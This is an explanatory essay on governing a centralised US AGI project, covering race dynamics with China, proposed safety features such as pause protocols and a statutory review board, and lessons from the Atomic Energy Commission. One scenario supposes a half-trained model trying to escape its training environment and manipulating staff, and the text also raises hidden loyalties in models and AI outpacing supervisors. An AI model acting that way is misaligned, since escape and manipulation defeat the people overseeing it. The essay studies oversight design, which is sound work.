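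AI built by private companies, outside any state project, has also alarmed governments. In March 2016 a program built by DeepMind, a company owned by Google, defeated the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. The Chinese government published its national AI plan two months later. In *AI Superpowers* (2018) the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the program's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Americans used the same phrase in January 2025 about a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund.

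Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition over AGI will intensify as part of the broader rivalry between the United States and China. The two governments already compete over trade, Taiwan and military power, so they will look for threats in each other's AI regardless of who funds it.

This makes it unlikely that a modest programme of American state backing would cause a race by itself. The argument is weaker for a centralised project, because rival governments care about who controls a technology as well as how much is spent on it. Companies that spend for profit may sell their models abroad, compete with each other and cut back if customers lose interest. If the American government took over their data centres to win a decisive lead, the country would have no more chips at first, but China would have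 good reason to think American intentions had changed.

The two influences are hard to separate. On 21 January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a privately financed plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Within days the state-owned Bank of China announced at least 1 trillion yuan of financing for the AI industry over five years. The bank must have prepared most of its plan beforehand. If the timing was a response to Stargate, Chinese officials might have been reacting to the private money, the president's presence or both.

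## What safeguards could bind a government project

A supporter of a centralised project could accept that it might frighten rivals, hide accidents or help someone seize power, but argue that good design would keep these dangers small. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse tries to work out such a design, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She imagines that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development, and takes no position on whether it will or should.

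Her main advice to the project's leaders is to keep open the option of not building AGI quickly. They would keep assessing how hard alignment is, and be ready to stop and negotiate with rivals if the project seemed unlikely to solve it in time.

### Seven safety features

She recommends seven features, each aimed at a particular failure:

1. Technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list. Engineers will usually see a danger first, and without such rules the leaders might hear of it too late.
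2. Pause protocols let staff stop a training run at once, and set limits beyond which work must halt. Otherwise a dangerous run might continue because nobody present had the authority to stop it.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, decides whether the project may train a much larger model or start using a new one internally. This prevents leaders who are eager for results from judging the safety of their own work.
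4. Internal auditors check whether staff follow the safety rules and whether the rules work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe. People who must weigh that risk against other goals may talk themselves into a low estimate.
5. A division for intelligence and diplomacy tracks rivals' progress and plans for crises. It is separate from the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
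6. A verification project develops ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI. Without them, two governments that both wanted to stop might not trust each other enough to do so.
7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority AI systems have and how far they may speed up the project's work, so that they do not outpace the people supervising them.

If ten people can review the project's research at its normal pace, the project might need 300 reviewers if AI made the work 30 times faster. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up but does not suggest a figure.

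She would put the verification project outside the secret core, perhaps in a national laboratory, so that foreign partners could take part. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure how enriched the uranium is, but at a data centre they would find no physical trace of what the chips had computed. The project might therefore design chips that work only with a current licence, or that nobody can link into a large cluster. Rivals have developed verification tools together before, as in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions.

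A centralised project could set limits more easily because no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring them. But the limits Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be very demanding. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to more systems, staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. For comparison, American nuclear regulators expect reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a comparable case for AI much more capable than existing models, so Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause.

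### When staff find a danger and leaders want to continue

Suppose an engineer sees signs that a half-trained model is trying to break out of its training environment. The project's director wants to finish the run because China seems close behind. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rules, events might go like this:

1. The engineer asks a designated colleague to stop the run, and the colleague does so. Senior staff take turns in this job, and whoever holds it stays away from the model in case it has learned to manipulate people.
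2. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams.
3. If these teams find the threat credible, they tell the board and a senior government official within several more hours. In an emergency, a message could go to the president and all the relevant teams at once.
4. The board decides whether to resume. The technical team must first present a safety case, and a simple majority of the board is not enough.

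These rules make it easier to pause a run than to restart it. Any member of staff or the president can start a pause, but only the board can let a disputed run continue. If the board had five members and needed a two-thirds majority, restarting would take four votes, so two members could block it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests modelling appointments on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. No more than three of its five members may come from one party, so under the same rule the president's party could not restart the run alone.

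A spy or a disgruntled employee could misuse the power to stop a run. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for longer pauses would limit the damage. The project could instead allow junior staff only to request a pause, but that might be too slow if a model could escape control within hours.

The engineer would have weaker options if the board sided with the director. A panel of three experts from outside the engineer's chain of command could review the dispute, and a representative could speak for the engineer to keep the complaint anonymous. An inspector general, an official who audits a government body, could demand records and report to Congress. The engineer could also refuse to work on the run, but others could continue it.

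American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". This might not help an engineer who warns of an AI disaster, because experts disagree about how likely such disasters are and when they might happen. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

The hardest case is when the board votes to stop and the president tells the director to carry on. The president's order would be illegal if Congress had given the board the final say. But the data centre would have no outside connection for security reasons, so nobody could shut it down remotely. The people inside would have to refuse the order, or someone would have to alert Congress or a court in time.

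### Keeping some power outside the project

The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, and would have no say over how the government used a model that worked as intended. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal largely leaves out power concentration. She does want a plan for responding to an attempted coup by people inside the project, and the response might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Such a plan would be little help if the plotter were the president, who commands the military.

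Forethought's idea addresses this problem more directly. The project would do only basic training and safety testing, while several companies would adapt and sell models close to its best. The government could also restrict the project's right to make money and require it to disclose what its models can do and how risky they are.

Under this arrangement, engineers outside the government would understand models close to the latest ones and might notice a hidden loyalty. Journalists, courts and opposition politicians could use capable AI to examine what officials were doing. The companies would also have a commercial reason to protest if the project stopped sharing its best work.

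The protection depends on what the companies receive. If they used the models on the project's computers, officials could cut them off within a day. Companies that held copies of the weights could keep using the models without permission, but they would need their own chips, and the extra copies would give thieves more targets. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Companies might then have the weights but too few chips to make much use of them.

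The delay before sharing also matters. If the project's models became twice as capable every three months, by some agreed measure, and it shared each one after six months, outsiders would always have models a quarter as capable as its best. A rule that only required access to "near-frontier" models could allow a very large gap.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already asked one body to develop a dangerous technology and keep it safe. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on atomic energy. In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, partly because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union. The AEC then had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written by two historians at the agency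 that took over the AEC's regulatory work, concludes that these functions were incompatible within one body.

The conflict soon became public. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's committee of outside safety experts reported that it had too little information to show that the reactor could operate there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction.

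Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, then revealed the experts' doubts to Congress. The AEC offered their report to its congressional oversight committee only if the committee kept it confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. In August the AEC voted three to one, with Murray opposed, to grant the permit. One commissioner in the majority admitted that "we are doing something that we ordinarily would not do", but feared that waiting would delay an important programme. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

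Congress responded in 1957 by making the experts' reports public and requiring a hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because Congress had attached them to an accident insurance bill that the agency badly wanted.

Walker and Wellock credit the AEC's regulators with imposing strict requirements despite protests from industry. But the regulators' licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while their staff grew by only about 50 per cent. The AEC also took money from safety research on existing reactors to develop a new type.

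In late 1970 and early 1971, small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors might fail. About 90 per cent of the emergency water escaped through the same break that had drained the model reactor, without reaching the core. The model differed greatly from a real reactor, so the tests did not settle the question. But the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep the results from the public, and even from its congressional overseers, while it hurriedly wrote new rules. When the news came out, critics called for a halt to licensing, and the AEC held public hearings that took 135 days.

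Outsiders also defeated the AEC in court. In July 1971, after environmentalists sued, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to consider their effects on the environment. The AEC did not appeal.

The AEC put its regulators under their own director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963, but this did not solve the problem because the same commissioners stayed in charge of both regulation and promotion. Congress voted to split the agency in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate energy research agency began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Safety was one motive, but President Richard Nixon had also wanted a new agency that would license nuclear plants faster during the energy crisis.

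The split gave safety regulators the final say, but it did not ensure they would notice every danger. In 1979, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the information together.

This history supports Hastings-Woodhouse's case for a board with legal authority. It gives less reason to trust her audit and risk teams if they answer to the same leaders as the people building AGI. The AEC's weapons plants may be a closer comparison, because there the government was judging its own work rather than a private company's. Congress did not create a safety board for those plants until 1988, and the Department of Energy must respond to the board's recommendations but still does not have to accept them.

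### Rules a government makes for itself

Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its own checks and balances "once it has huge amounts of power". Even legal rules may not hold. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. In June 2025 he also fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body that Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model for her board.

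The table sorts the main safeguards by who could defeat them and who could resist.

| Safeguard | Who could defeat it | Who outside the project could resist |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules, staff pauses, risk estimates and limits on automated research | The project's leaders, by changing or ignoring the rules | Nobody directly, though staff could resign or go to Congress |
| Intelligence and diplomacy division | The president, by ignoring its advice | Almost nobody |
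| Board created by law | The president, by replacing its members or defying it | Courts and Congress |
| Inspector general | The president, by dismissal | Courts and Congress |
| Chip-based checks under a treaty | A government that leaves the treaty | The other governments |
| Sharing models with companies | Officials, by cutting off access | Courts, and companies that hold weights and chips |
| Sharing control with allies | The US government, by taking over | Allies that supply essential chips or machines |

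The safeguards in the first two rows depend on goodwill, but they could still prevent accidents. A president who does not want a catastrophe has good reason to welcome early warnings and an easy way to stop. These safeguards are much weaker when leaders believe that a rival is about to win, and they offer almost no protection against leaders who want to misuse AI.

Courts and Congress could restrain such leaders, but only if they learned in time what those leaders were doing. The law required the AEC to keep its oversight committee "fully and currently informed", yet the AEC held back the experts' report in 1956 and the cooling tests in 1971. Congress learned of the report because Murray spoke up. Reserving board seats for the president's opponents and letting each member brief Congress in secret might therefore achieve more than adding another internal audit team.

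Congress might also act too slowly. It took 18 years to split the AEC after the dispute over the Detroit reactor, while a project might train a frontier model in 100 days. Congress would have the most influence before the project began, when officials still needed its approval and money. As it did in 1957, it could refuse to pass the legislation they wanted unless the safeguards were included. Forethought's limit on the project's right to make money would help Congress keep this influence, because a project that could sell its own AI might stop needing public funds.

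Competing developers can act as a check without a vote in Congress. Because Anthropic was an independent company, it could publicly refuse the Department of War's terms and sue. A centralised project would remove most of this protection unless several companies kept their own weights, chips and skilled staff. But companies with all of these could start training frontier models again, which would bring back some of the race that the project was supposed to end.
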